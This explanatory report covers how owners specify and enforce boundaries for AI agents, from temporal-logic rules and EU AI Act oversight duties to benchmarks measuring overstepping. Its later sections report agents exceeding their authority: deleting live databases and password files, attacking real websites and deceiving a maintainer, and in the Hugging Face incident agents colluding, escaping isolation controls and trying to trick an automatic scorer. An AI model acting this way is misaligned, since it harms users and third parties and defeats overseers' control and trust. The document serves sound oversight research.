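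Some writers go further and deny that people ever had the control they fear losing. In a recent version of this view, Watson and Brezovec argue that complex systems, such as political systems and public debate, follow their own internal logic, and that outsiders can disturb such systems but not command them. They therefore recommend observing how a system works and shaping the conditions around it. Chin and colleagues reply that someone who reliably gets the results she wants this way is in control by their definition, if imperfectly.

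The sceptics are right that nobody commands an economy, and it would be a mistake to expect anyone to command millions of interacting agents. But if nobody is ever in control, we can't use the word "control" to distinguish an owner who can stop her agent within a second from one who has to run across the house. A single agent is also much easier to control than a society, because its actions pass through a harness that can block them.

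### What European law requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Whoever develops a *high-risk* AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with malfunctions;
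- remain aware of the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The list closely resembles the control loop of Chin and colleagues because it includes sensing, deciding and intervening. Its last item is close to obedience, and its mention of a safe state addresses the problem of the electricity network. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, much as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues match authority with ability.

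An owner who can't see her agent would clearly fall short of this standard, and the warning about over-reliance is meant for people like the owner who relies on the agent's own reports. The other two operators are harder to judge. Article 14 sets no time limit for a stop to take effect, although oversight that always comes too late is hardly effective. It also doesn't mention harm that builds up over many approved steps, so a company could give its overseer fifty accurate approval requests and claim that she could monitor everything.

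The duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only tidies its owner's newsletters would normally not count as high-risk. If a company let the same agent sort job applications, it probably would, because recruitment is one of the listed uses.

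## Ways of writing a boundary down

The owner can state a boundary in a sentence, such as "delete nothing without my approval." She could also take away the agent's delete tool, cap the number of deletions, or have the harness check for her approval before each one. These similar-sounding rules allow different sequences of actions.

### Forms of specification

The simplest boundary is a list of permitted tools, often with limits on their arguments, such as "may send mail, but only to addresses inside the company". *RAISE* (2026) explains that Cedar, a language for access rules, denies any request that no rule permits. An agent therefore can't use a tool that the rules' author forgot to mention. But a fixed list can't make permission for a deletion depend on whether the owner has approved it.

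Roles attach permissions to a job. A company could give a hundred agents the role of "mail assistant", which might let them archive messages but not delete them. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) works with a standard from the American agency NIST that puts assignments, permissions, prohibitions and duties into one graph. A role doesn't depend on the owner's latest instructions. The harness can make permissions follow them by issuing a capability token for each message she approves, but the agent can use each token until somebody cancels it.

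A *budget* limits a total. If action $a_i$ costs $c(a_i)$ in money, messages or minutes, the rule is

$$\sum_i c(a_i)\le B.$$

A budget on the agent's actions protects against small steps that add up, such as archiving four thousand messages. But archiving a contract counts the same as archiving junk, so the agent can use the whole budget on the wrong messages.

Rules about order say what must come before what. Logicians write them in *temporal logic*, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. With $\Box$ for "at every step" and $\mathbf{O}$ for "at this or some earlier step", the inbox rule for every message $m$ is

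$$\Box\big(\text{delete}(m)\Rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\text{approve}(m)\big).$$

Such a rule cannot restrict anything that its events do not record. If they record that a reply was sent but not its contents, the rule can require approval before the reply is sent but cannot require that the reply contain no secrets.

*Information-flow* rules cover that case. Give each piece of data $x$ a set $R(x)$ of people who may see it. A text $y$ that draws on several pieces may go only to people who may see all of them:

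$$R(y)=\bigcap_{x\text{ used in }y}R(x).$$

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context a model used. If the harness assumes the model used everything, then after the agent reads the whole inbox, $R(y)$ will usually contain only the owner, and the agent can't reply to anyone else.

A limit on side effects compares the situation before and after the agent acts. For example, every message must still be in the mailbox or the archive unless the owner approved its removal. Since the rule doesn't mention tools, it covers methods that its author never thought of. But it works only for effects that someone can observe. A program can compare two lists of messages, but it can't check what a colleague does after reading a misleading email.

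Plain language can express any rule the owner can describe, but there is often no definite answer to whether an agent has followed it. *interwhen* (2026) gives "respond as soon as possible" as an example of a rule that is hard to check. Dantas and colleagues see a similar weakness in Constitutional AI, a training method that relies on 58 written principles, because two principles may conflict and nobody can prove that a model complies with any of them.

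Real policies need several of these forms. *ActPlane* (2026), which describes a system that applies rules to agents through the operating system, examined 607 plain-language policies. Of these, 28% needed a condition on the order of events, 35% needed an exception beginning with "unless", and 16% marked files so that the system could track where their contents went.

### The inbox rule in six versions

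A few traces are enough to show how the forms differ. In three of them, mail disappears against the owner's wishes:

- The agent deletes message 12 without asking.
- She approves deleting message 12, then changes her mind and says so, and the agent deletes it anyway.
- The agent creates a forwarding rule with the option "keep no copy", so new messages leave the mailbox as they arrive.

In a fourth trace, she approves deleting message 12 and the agent deletes it, as she wants.

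| Version of the rule | No approval | Approval withdrawn | Forwarding without a copy | Approved deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list: everything except delete | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| Budget: at most five deletions a day | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Token: one for each approved message | forbidden | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Order: approval at some earlier step | forbidden | allowed | allowed | allowed |
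| Order: approval, and no withdrawal since | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Side effects: no message leaves without current approval | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |

The formula above is the version that asks for approval at some earlier step. It allows the deletion after she has changed her mind, because she did approve it once. Temporal logic can repair this with $\mathbf{S}$, for "since":

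$$\Box\big(\text{delete}(m)\Rightarrow(\neg\,\text{withdraw}(m)\ \mathbf{S}\ \text{approve}(m))\big).$$

Now there must be an approval that she has not withdrawn. The token version needs a similar repair, so that a withdrawal cancels the token.

Only the limit on side effects classifies all four traces correctly. It is also the hardest to apply, because the harness has to block the forwarding rule itself, before any mail leaves. The owner's original sentence arguably covers this case too, since a sensible reader would count forwarding without keeping a copy as deletion, but then the outcome depends on how the model interprets the sentence.

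### Deciding where the boundary should lie

An exact rule is of little use if it protects the wrong thing. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies what needs protecting by adapting *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a safety method from fields such as aviation. STPA is used to find dangers that arise from the way parts interact, even when each part works correctly.

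Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues, even though there is no attacker and every tool works correctly.

The analysis goes from people to rules:

1. List everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it, such as the others invited to the meeting.
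2. Write down what each of them values, and turn it into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information.
3. Work out what the agent could do to cause each loss, such as putting private details in an email.
4. Decide which losses are important enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.
5. Turn each requirement into a specification about tools and data.

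For the calendar agent, this produces an information-flow rule that no email may contain data that must be kept from its recipient, and an order rule that the agent must notify everyone invited after each change.

Doshi and colleagues then sort behaviour into four tiers. Applied to the inbox agent, they might look like this:

| Tier | Meaning | Inbox example |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | The agent acts without asking | Archive up to 50 newsletters a day |
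| Confirmation | The owner decides | Delete a message |
| Blocklist | The harness always refuses | Forward mail automatically to an outside address |
| Mustlist | The agent has to do it | List every deletion in a daily report |

The allowlist, confirmation and blocklist correspond to the verdicts "alone", "refer" and "never". The mustlist adds duties, which a harness can't enforce just by blocking actions.

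Low-risk behaviour goes on the allowlist and unacceptable behaviour on the blocklist, while the owner confirms what is uncertain or moderately risky. Developers set the dividing lines by how severe and how likely a loss is. One tool can fall into several tiers. An agent might write to colleagues without confirmation but need it before writing to outsiders. The choice of tier also depends on whether someone can undo the action. An owner can't take back an email that someone has read, but if deleted mail stays in the trash for 30 days, she could reasonably let the agent delete newsletters without asking.

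Doshi and colleagues tested their framework by describing it in Alloy, a modelling language with a tool that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the framework's rules, the search found a sequence that leaked private data into an email. With the rules, it found no leak, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify people. The test covers only the leaks the modellers described, and they may have missed other losses. The result also depends on correct labels for what each tool can do, which data is confidential and which sources are trustworthy. They want tool makers to supply these labels, and a label of "unsure" could trigger a question to the user. They restrict the method to agents with one narrow job, because precise requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose agent.

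### Translating plain language into formal rules

Few owners can write temporal logic, so developers have language models translate owners' rules into it. A harness applies a mistranslated rule as consistently as a correct one. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule system for agents' tools, warns that a wrong rule or a missing exception produces wrong decisions, however predictable the system is. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance, because an agent can pass a check against the wrong rule while breaking the rule its owner intended.

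They also call specification the bottleneck in making agents safe, and cite a benchmark on which models translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions correctly. The benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), tests whether models can turn descriptions of small puzzles into PDDL, a formal language for telling a planning program the starting situation and the goal. The puzzles involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting tiles. A program checked whether each translation described the same problem as the correct version. GPT-4o got the lower score, although 96.1% of its translations were valid PDDL and 94.4% were solvable. Gemma 2 27B, the best model with extra training on the task, got the higher score.

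These figures are weaker evidence about boundaries than they seem. A significant share of the errors came from models adding object types, which many published examples of these puzzles use but the benchmark's versions did not. The puzzles also describe goals, whereas a boundary consists largely of prohibitions.

The figures are also out of date. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave newer models about 60 puzzles of the same three kinds and allowed up to two rounds of corrections. GPT-5.5 translated 93% correctly, or 98% when the prompt included a worked example, and Claude Opus 4.7 translated all of them correctly. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini translated only 27% correctly, or 42% with an example. On problems involving time and quantities, only 7% to 25% of the two stronger models' translations matched the reference version,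 but a translation that doesn't match may still be correct.

Models also do fairly well at translating sentences from people who don't know the formal language. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals from staff at their company, more than half of them written by people with no experience of PDDL. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the vocabulary provided, but each model still wrote a formal version of two to four of these. An owner who asks her agent to "keep whatever I'll need later" could similarly get an exact rule that means something else.

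Results are worse for rules that look more like boundaries. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model translating 372 access policies directly got fewer than one in six fully right. Usually it produced no rule for a valid requirement, which the policy's author would notice, but a missing prohibition is easier to overlook. In eight cases that called for prohibitions, direct translation included every required prohibition in three, while a method that broke the work into steps did so in seven.

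Rules about time are also difficult to translate. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 correctly translated 69% of sentences into a logic about what agents can bring about, as judged by another model. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that translation succeeds less often as formulas get longer and their time conditions more deeply nested. The length of the original sentence had a less consistent effect, so a short sentence can still be hard to translate. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), the models often translated just one half of a rule that only the person who started a call may talk and the others may only listen.

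*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes two properties to check when translating English requirements into formal rules. A translation has *coverage* if it includes every relevant requirement, and *faithfulness* if each of its rules is justified by a requirement. To test faithfulness, a model that hasn't seen the original sentence translates the formal rule back into English, and the system compares the result with the original. Checks by a model can also fail. Rosa and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as a critic of translations, and when they reviewed 24 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 13.

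Dantas and colleagues are therefore probably right that specification remains a bottleneck, although their main figure no longer supports that claim well. Unlike a benchmark rule, an owner's new rule comes with no correct translation to compare against, so she has to judge the translation herself. Showing her example traces seems more promising than showing her formulas, because she may not understand the symbol $\mathbf{S}$, but she can say whether the agent should be allowed to delete message 12 after she has changed her mind.

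### Rules that users write themselves

Another approach avoids translation by giving users a short form to fill in. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who had no professional software background. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, from sorting the inbox and calendar to a trip to the airport.

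The day's task required 11 of the actions, such as booking a \$35 ride to the airport. The assistant proposed seven others that went beyond it: calling the airport, buying travel insurance for \$12, buying a lounge pass for \$25, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven extra ones. The third group wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

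| | Approve each action | Model decides when to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of questions | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Extra actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Extra actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group that wrote its own rules blocked the fewest extra actions. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference from the group that approved each action remained statistically significant, but the difference from the model-assisted group did not. All three groups completed most of the required actions and reported feeling highly in control.

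Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules settled little in advance. Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under "allow". It is unclear why people approved so many. Those who chose "never" for a category didn't see its questions, so those who did see them may have been more permissive. But this can't fully explain it, since the 133 approvals alone make up 54% of all the extra actions in this group, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action.

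By the definitions used here, an action that the user approves is within the authorised scope, so these 133 actions were not breaches. A user may sincerely be glad to have travel insurance, for example. But some approvals contradicted what participants had said earlier. Participants were asked about 56 actions after answering "never" to a similar example before the day began, and they approved 24 of them.

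The study has other weaknesses. No real money or mail was at stake, and Yan added more people to the group with its own rules after random assignment had ended. The result was similar among the randomly assigned participants, but only 16 of them had written rules.

Four broad categories may also be too few. "Never spend money" would have blocked the ride that the user wanted, and "allow" would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. A simple budget has the same problem. With a limit of \$40, an agent that bought the insurance and the lounge pass first would have had only \$3 left for the ride. But the broad categories are only part of the problem. Only 10 of the 35 chose "never" for private information, although it would have blocked nothing the user wanted, since both actions in that category were extra ones. They couldn't have known this when they wrote their rules.

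Asking is also less cautious than it looks. Suppose an action is one the owner would regret with probability $p$, that the loss would then be $L$, that each question costs her $c$ in time and attention, and that she refuses a bad action with probability $q$. Acting alone costs $pL$ on average and asking costs $c+(1-q)pL$, so asking is better only if

$$pL>\frac{c}{q}.$$

If we count the extra actions as bad, $q$ was about 0.6 for people who approved each action and 0.33 for people who had written rules. Asking would be worthwhile only if the expected loss exceeded about 1.7 times the burden of a question in the first group, and 3 times in the second.

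A decisive rule needs something to recognise the actions it covers. Yan separately tested a model that sorted tools into categories by their descriptions. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered. Referring uncertain cases to the user lowered this to 11%.

The study suggests that ordinary users need more help specifying a boundary than a blank form with three choices, but it doesn't show that they can't specify one. A developer who knows the tools is better placed to do the hazard analysis and propose narrow rules. The owner can correct the proposal by looking at example traces, because she knows things the developer doesn't, such as which client's messages she always keeps. Yan suggests showing users which actions a rule would refer back to them before they choose it, and turning repeated approvals for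 one recipient into a rule for that recipient alone. For actions the user can undo, the agent could give her a short countdown in which to cancel, instead of asking first.

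## Whether agents respect boundaries that nothing enforces

In many deployments, a boundary exists only as text in the agent's context, however carefully the owner words it, and the harness carries out whatever the model requests. In 2026, two groups of researchers measured how often agents overstep such boundaries by giving them everyday jobs and leaving the forbidden actions available. The two groups seem to disagree about how much the choice of harness matters.

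### AuthorizationBench

Zhang and colleagues, who hold that overstepping is a breach even when it does no harm, published a benchmark called AuthorizationBench in October 2026. Each task has an *authorisation contract* with three parts:

- the instruction $I$ that the principal gives the agent;
- the completion criteria $\mathcal C$, any one of which is enough to finish the job;
- the out-of-authorisation actions $\mathcal O$, any one of which counts as overstepping.

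A language model acts as judge. It reads the whole trace and decides separately whether the agent finished and whether it overstepped. Over $n$ runs, the overstepping rate is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{\text{run } i\text{ contains some } o\in\mathcal O_i\}.$$

In one task, the principal asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult an online forum, but she doesn't authorise it to post from her account. The agent oversteps by posting a reply that contains sensitive code, and then gives her the correct fix.

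Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, drawing on social media, forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. Language models turned each case into a simulated task, then produced variants by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of temptation, one at a time. This gave 286 tasks in ten fields, including travel, finance and healthcare.

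Every task puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. Most of the 14 kinds of pressure are ordinary, such as an expired instruction from an earlier conversation that seems to still apply, or a proper procedure that takes more steps than an available shortcut. The two malicious kinds are a planted command and a forged document that makes the agent's authority look wider than it is. Nothing stops the agent from overstepping, but it can always finish the task without doing so. It can also contact the principal, played by another model, who replies only when contacted and refuses any listed action the agent proposes.

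Zhang and colleagues tested four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) at two levels of reasoning effort, meaning how much the model works through a problem before it acts. With three harnesses, that made $286\times 8\times 3=6{,}864$ runs. The agents overstepped in 1,315 of them, or 19.2%. On OpenAI's harness at high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of any combination (10.5%) and GLM 5.3 had the highest (26.6%). Average rates varied more across models (15.4% to 23.7%) than across harnesses (18.1% to 19.7%).

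| Comparison | Overstepping rates |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
| Overstepping does direct harm, or doesn't (91 matched pairs of tasks) | 17.9% and 20.8% |
| Malicious or ordinary pressure (87 matched pairs) | 17.6% and 23.5% |
| Agent contacts the principal before finishing, or doesn't | 14.0% and 21.6% |

Agents overstepped their scope in 19.1% of the 6,327 runs in which they completed the task, so completion does not show that an agent stayed in scope. Some agents overstepped and still failed. In one run, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a target figure in its workspace, but the agent searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file, and ran out of steps.

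The result on reasoning effort combines two opposite changes. When the models reasoned more, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Both changes were statistically significant. Longer reasoning might help a model notice a boundary, but it might also lead the model to justify crossing it.

The difference between harmful and harmless oversteps could be due to chance ($p=0.12$), so there is little sign that agents were more careful when overstepping would do harm. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the exception, with an overstep rate of 17.9% when overstepping was harmful and 24.4% when it was harmless. Tasks in which overstepping did no direct harm accounted for 36.6% of oversteps, which a test that measured only damage would have missed.

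Ordinary pressure led to significantly more overstepping than malicious pressure did ($p=0.002$). One likely reason is that developers train models to resist planted commands, but an owner's expired instruction doesn't look like an attack. The malicious material was fixed in advance, so the result is weak evidence about skilled attackers, who adapt their wording.

### Whether asking keeps an agent in scope

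Agents contacted the principal before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. Agents overstepped less often in runs where they made contact, and the gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort and field. But the experiment didn't randomly assign agents to ask or not, so it doesn't show that asking reduced overstepping. An obvious boundary might both prompt an agent to ask and be easier to respect.

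In 313 runs the agent both contacted the principal and overstepped, but in 214 of these it made contact only after it had first overstepped, too late for an answer to prevent it. In 2,034 runs the agent asked while it was still within scope, and it overstepped later in 99 of them (4.9%). This rate overstates the benefit of asking, because an agent that oversteps with its first action never has a chance to ask beforehand.

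The simulated principal is also unusually dependable because it refuses every listed action, whereas the people in Yan's study of permission rules approved at least 40% of the extra actions their assistant proposed. Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real principals should be done before anyone concludes from the association that asking helps.

### Overeager coding agents

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, concentrated on agents that write software and run commands on a developer's computer. They call an action overeager if it is outside the authorised scope and also either changes something or reads something sensitive. Let $W(a)$ be everything that action $a$ changes, $D(a)$ everything it reads, and $R$ a list of sensitive places, such as files of passwords, drawn up beforehand. Then $a$ is overeager if

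$$a\notin A(h)\ \wedge\ \big(W(a)\ne\varnothing\ \vee\ D(a)\cap R\ne\varnothing\big).$$

This definition of overeagerness is narrower than the definition of an out-of-scope action. An agent that opens an unrelated but unimportant file has left its scope without being overeager. The same is true of an agent that looks through somebody's holiday photographs, unless the photographs are on the list.

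A typical task is to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth looks like an old leftover but holds the only copy of the passwords for the live system. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four products that Qu and colleagues tested on this folder destroyed the passwords. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

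The full benchmark has 500 such scenarios, and the four products ran them about 7,500 times in all with six models. Fixed rules, applied to a log of commands and to copies of the files from before and after, decide whether a run was overeager. Before admitting a scenario, Qu and colleagues checked it against three scripted agents, one cautious, one moderate and one overeager. If $T$ is the set of traps that each agent sets off, they required

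$$T_{\text{cautious}}\subseteq T_{\text{moderate}}\subseteq T_{\text{overeager}},\qquad T_{\text{cautious}}\ne T_{\text{overeager}}.$$

The check is meant to exclude scenarios that even a careful agent would fail and scenarios that no agent would fail. It excluded none, since all five rejected candidates were duplicates.

### Stating the scope in the prompt

Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of the prompt for each of 76 scenarios, identical except that only one contained a passage on the scope of consent. They ran all of these prompts with Claude Code.

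| Model | Scope stated | Scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

A test that tells an agent where the boundary lies doesn't measure whether the agent can work that out for itself. But stating the boundary is useful to an owner, because a few sentences prevented most of the overstepping, at least in short runs where those sentences stay in the context.

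It is uncertain how much stating the scope helps. In the main benchmark, which also varied the prompt style, the number of distracting files and other features, stating the scope lowered GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points, which is well within chance. Qu and colleagues regard the 76 scenarios as especially sensitive to wording and the 17-point effect as an upper limit. Results on that small set also varied with the random seed. Without the statement, MiniMax-M2.7's rate was 21.1% with one seed and 6.6% with another.

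### Whether the harness matters

Qu and colleagues found much larger differences between harnesses than Zhang and colleagues did. Across the models they tried, agents were overeager in 11.8% to 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 5.4% to 13.8% in OpenAI's Codex CLI, 10.0% to 16.9% in Google's Gemini CLI, and 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands, an open-source harness that asks before it continues. The same model, Sonnet 4.6, was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. OpenHands had the lower rate even though it finished more of its tasks (74.8%, compared with 69.9% for Claude Code).

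These rates were measured with the products' permission gates switched off. A developer who leaves Claude Code's approval prompts on would see many of these actions before they happened.

OpenHands had no such advantage in AuthorizationBench, where its rate was 18.1%, against 19.6% and 19.7% for the other two harnesses. The two studies used different versions of OpenHands and different kinds of tasks, so the discrepancy has several possible explanations. The most plausible is that OpenHands agents didn't ask more often than the others in AuthorizationBench. They contacted the principal before finishing in 32% of runs, compared with 35% on OpenAI's harness and 28% on Anthropic's. If that explanation is right, stopping to ask is what protected users in the earlier study, and an operator could add that behavior to other harnesses. But neither experiment varied that behavior by itself.

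### What the rates mean

Zhang and colleagues write that a user can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of every five tasks, but this applies only to tasks like the 286 in their study. All 286 derive from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, and each contains a deliberate temptation, which most requests to an inbox agent do not.

Suppose that one request in 50 is as tempting as the benchmark's tasks and that the agent never oversteps in the others. Its overall rate would then be

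$$0.02\times 0.192\approx 0.4\%.$$

An owner who makes 20 requests a day would still see an overstep about every 13 days. Nobody knows the real proportion of tempting requests, and it probably varies widely between owners.

The rate is also easy to misread as a chance that every run takes afresh. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of an overstep, the share of cases with at least one in three attempts would be

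$$1-(1-0.192)^3\approx 47\%.$$

The result was 24.3%, so an agent tends to repeat its behavior on the same task, whether it overstepped or stayed in scope. This consistency is useful to an owner who delegates the same task every week, although Yue's inbox shows that it may not hold when the task gets bigger.

The labels contain errors too. A person and the model judge agreed about overstepping in 97 of 100 of Zhang and colleagues' runs. In one of the disputed runs, the principal asked the AI agent to send her performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venue, the city, the type of ticket and a short memo. The person called this overstepping, but the judge did not. Errors on this scale hardly affect the overall figure of 19.2%, but they are larger than the differences between harnesses.

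Qu and colleagues' fixed rules were stricter than the human reviewers. In a sample of 50 runs, the rules labelled 25 as overeager. The reviewers agreed on 19 of those and found no others. The six false alarms all came from one type of scenario, in which a file may change between the agent's check and its action. In one repetition of the experiment, that type accounted for nearly a fifth of Claude Code's recorded violations, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower than the published ones.

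Other features of the tests lower the figures. AuthorizationBench counts only the oversteps on each task's list, so it misses any that nobody thought to include. Its runs last about five minutes and at most 35 turns, which gives an instruction little time to lose influence or drop out of the context.

The ranking of models also deserves some caution, because two of the tested models helped build the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote and checked many of the scenarios and had the lowest rate. But GLM 5.3 drafted the contracts and had the highest rate, so helping to build the tasks didn't give a model an obvious advantage.

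### Incidents in 2026

Real incidents show how agents behave when the consequences are real, and researchers did not create the temptation on purpose. They rarely reveal how often agents cross boundaries, because nobody publishes the runs in which nothing happened.

Qu and colleagues cite a case that closely resembles their scenarios. Jer Crane of PocketOS reported that Cursor, a coding agent running one of Anthropic's Claude models, had deleted the company's live database in nine seconds while working on a migration. The agent didn't ask anyone to confirm the deletion, which also destroyed the backup stored alongside the database. Like the Replit agent that deleted records of executives, it used its access in a way that its job didn't entitle it to.

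The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, came across a more surprising case in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI had given them open internet access to download tools and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope. It didn't specify what they could and couldn't do on the internet.

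In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, or using real outside services. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

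Here the permitted scope was much wider than the authorised scope. The network settings allowed the agents to contact anyone, and no instruction told them not to deceive strangers. AISI explains that such an instruction hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as people intend. A human tester hired to attack a practice network would hardly think the job included manipulating members of the public, so these actions were outside the agents' implied authority.

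AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world. Mistakes in some prompts led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task within its intended scope. These mistakes explain only part of the behaviour, because agents acted the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

In another case, Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, told models to exploit weaknesses in a simulated environment. It also told them that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Irregular had invented a name for one target that happened to belong to a real website, and a model broke into the site and used login details it found there. OpenAI says that the model mistook the site for part of the simulation. If so, better obedience would not have prevented the break-in, because the model arguably stayed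 within its authority as a reasonable agent would have understood it, although Irregular had no right to authorise an attack on somebody else's website.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the same month, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to retrieve a secret string by exploiting a specified weakness in a piece of software. According to OpenAI, technical controls were supposed to isolate the agents from the internet. The agents got around those controls and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and ignorance doesn't explain why they did so.

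METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides the best evidence about why. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices, where they studied over a thousand transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later joined the attack despite recognising that it was out of scope for their tasks. METR concludes that the agents' main aim was to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

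This is the strongest evidence that an agent can identify a boundary correctly and still cross it, but there are reasons not to generalise too far. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a small minority took part. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Most of the activity came from the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. Redwood Research (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of it. But GPT-5.6 Sol also had the lowest overstepping rate in AuthorizationBench, so a comparatively good score there doesn't rule out taking part in activity like this.

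The research model's training may have contributed. OpenAI reports that it trained the model while agents already had an unapproved way to exchange messages and reach the internet. If using it helped agents complete tasks, training could have reinforced the habit. On 27 June, before the attack, staff traced unusual activity to an ExploitGym test, and those on call advised there was no need to stop it.

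Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake. AISI's tests also included tasks that were hopeless or seemed so, and Lee and colleagues found that persistence doubled violations on tasks an agent couldn't finish without breaking a rule. But every AuthorizationBench task has a solution within the authorised scope, so its rates don't cover one of the circumstances in which agents seem most likely to overstep. Operators would do well to give agents an acceptable way to report that they can't do the job.

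### Surveys of companies

The most widely quoted figure on out-of-scope actions is that 65% of companies have seen an agent take one. It comes from a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates for Cequence Security, which sells security products for AI agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 202 technology and security leaders took part. According to TechInformed, their organisations all had at least 1,000 employees and were deploying or evaluating agents.

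The 65% combines two answers. In 29% of the organisations, an agent's action had a measurable impact, and in another 36%, someone caught the action before it did material harm. IT Brew reports the 29% as a share of the affected companies, but it is a share of all the organisations surveyed. Of the 202 respondents, about 59 reported an impact and 72 a near miss, for a total of 131.

The sponsor's interest is a reason for care, but a more basic problem is that the survey counts companies, not actions. A company whose agents overstepped once in a million runs counts the same as one whose agents overstep every hour, so the 65% can't be compared with the 19.2% from AuthorizationBench. The more a company uses agents, the more likely it is to have seen at least one overstep, even if each agent is very reliable. For example, if an agent oversteps in one run in 10,000, the chance of at least one overstep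 in 10,000 independent runs is about 63%.

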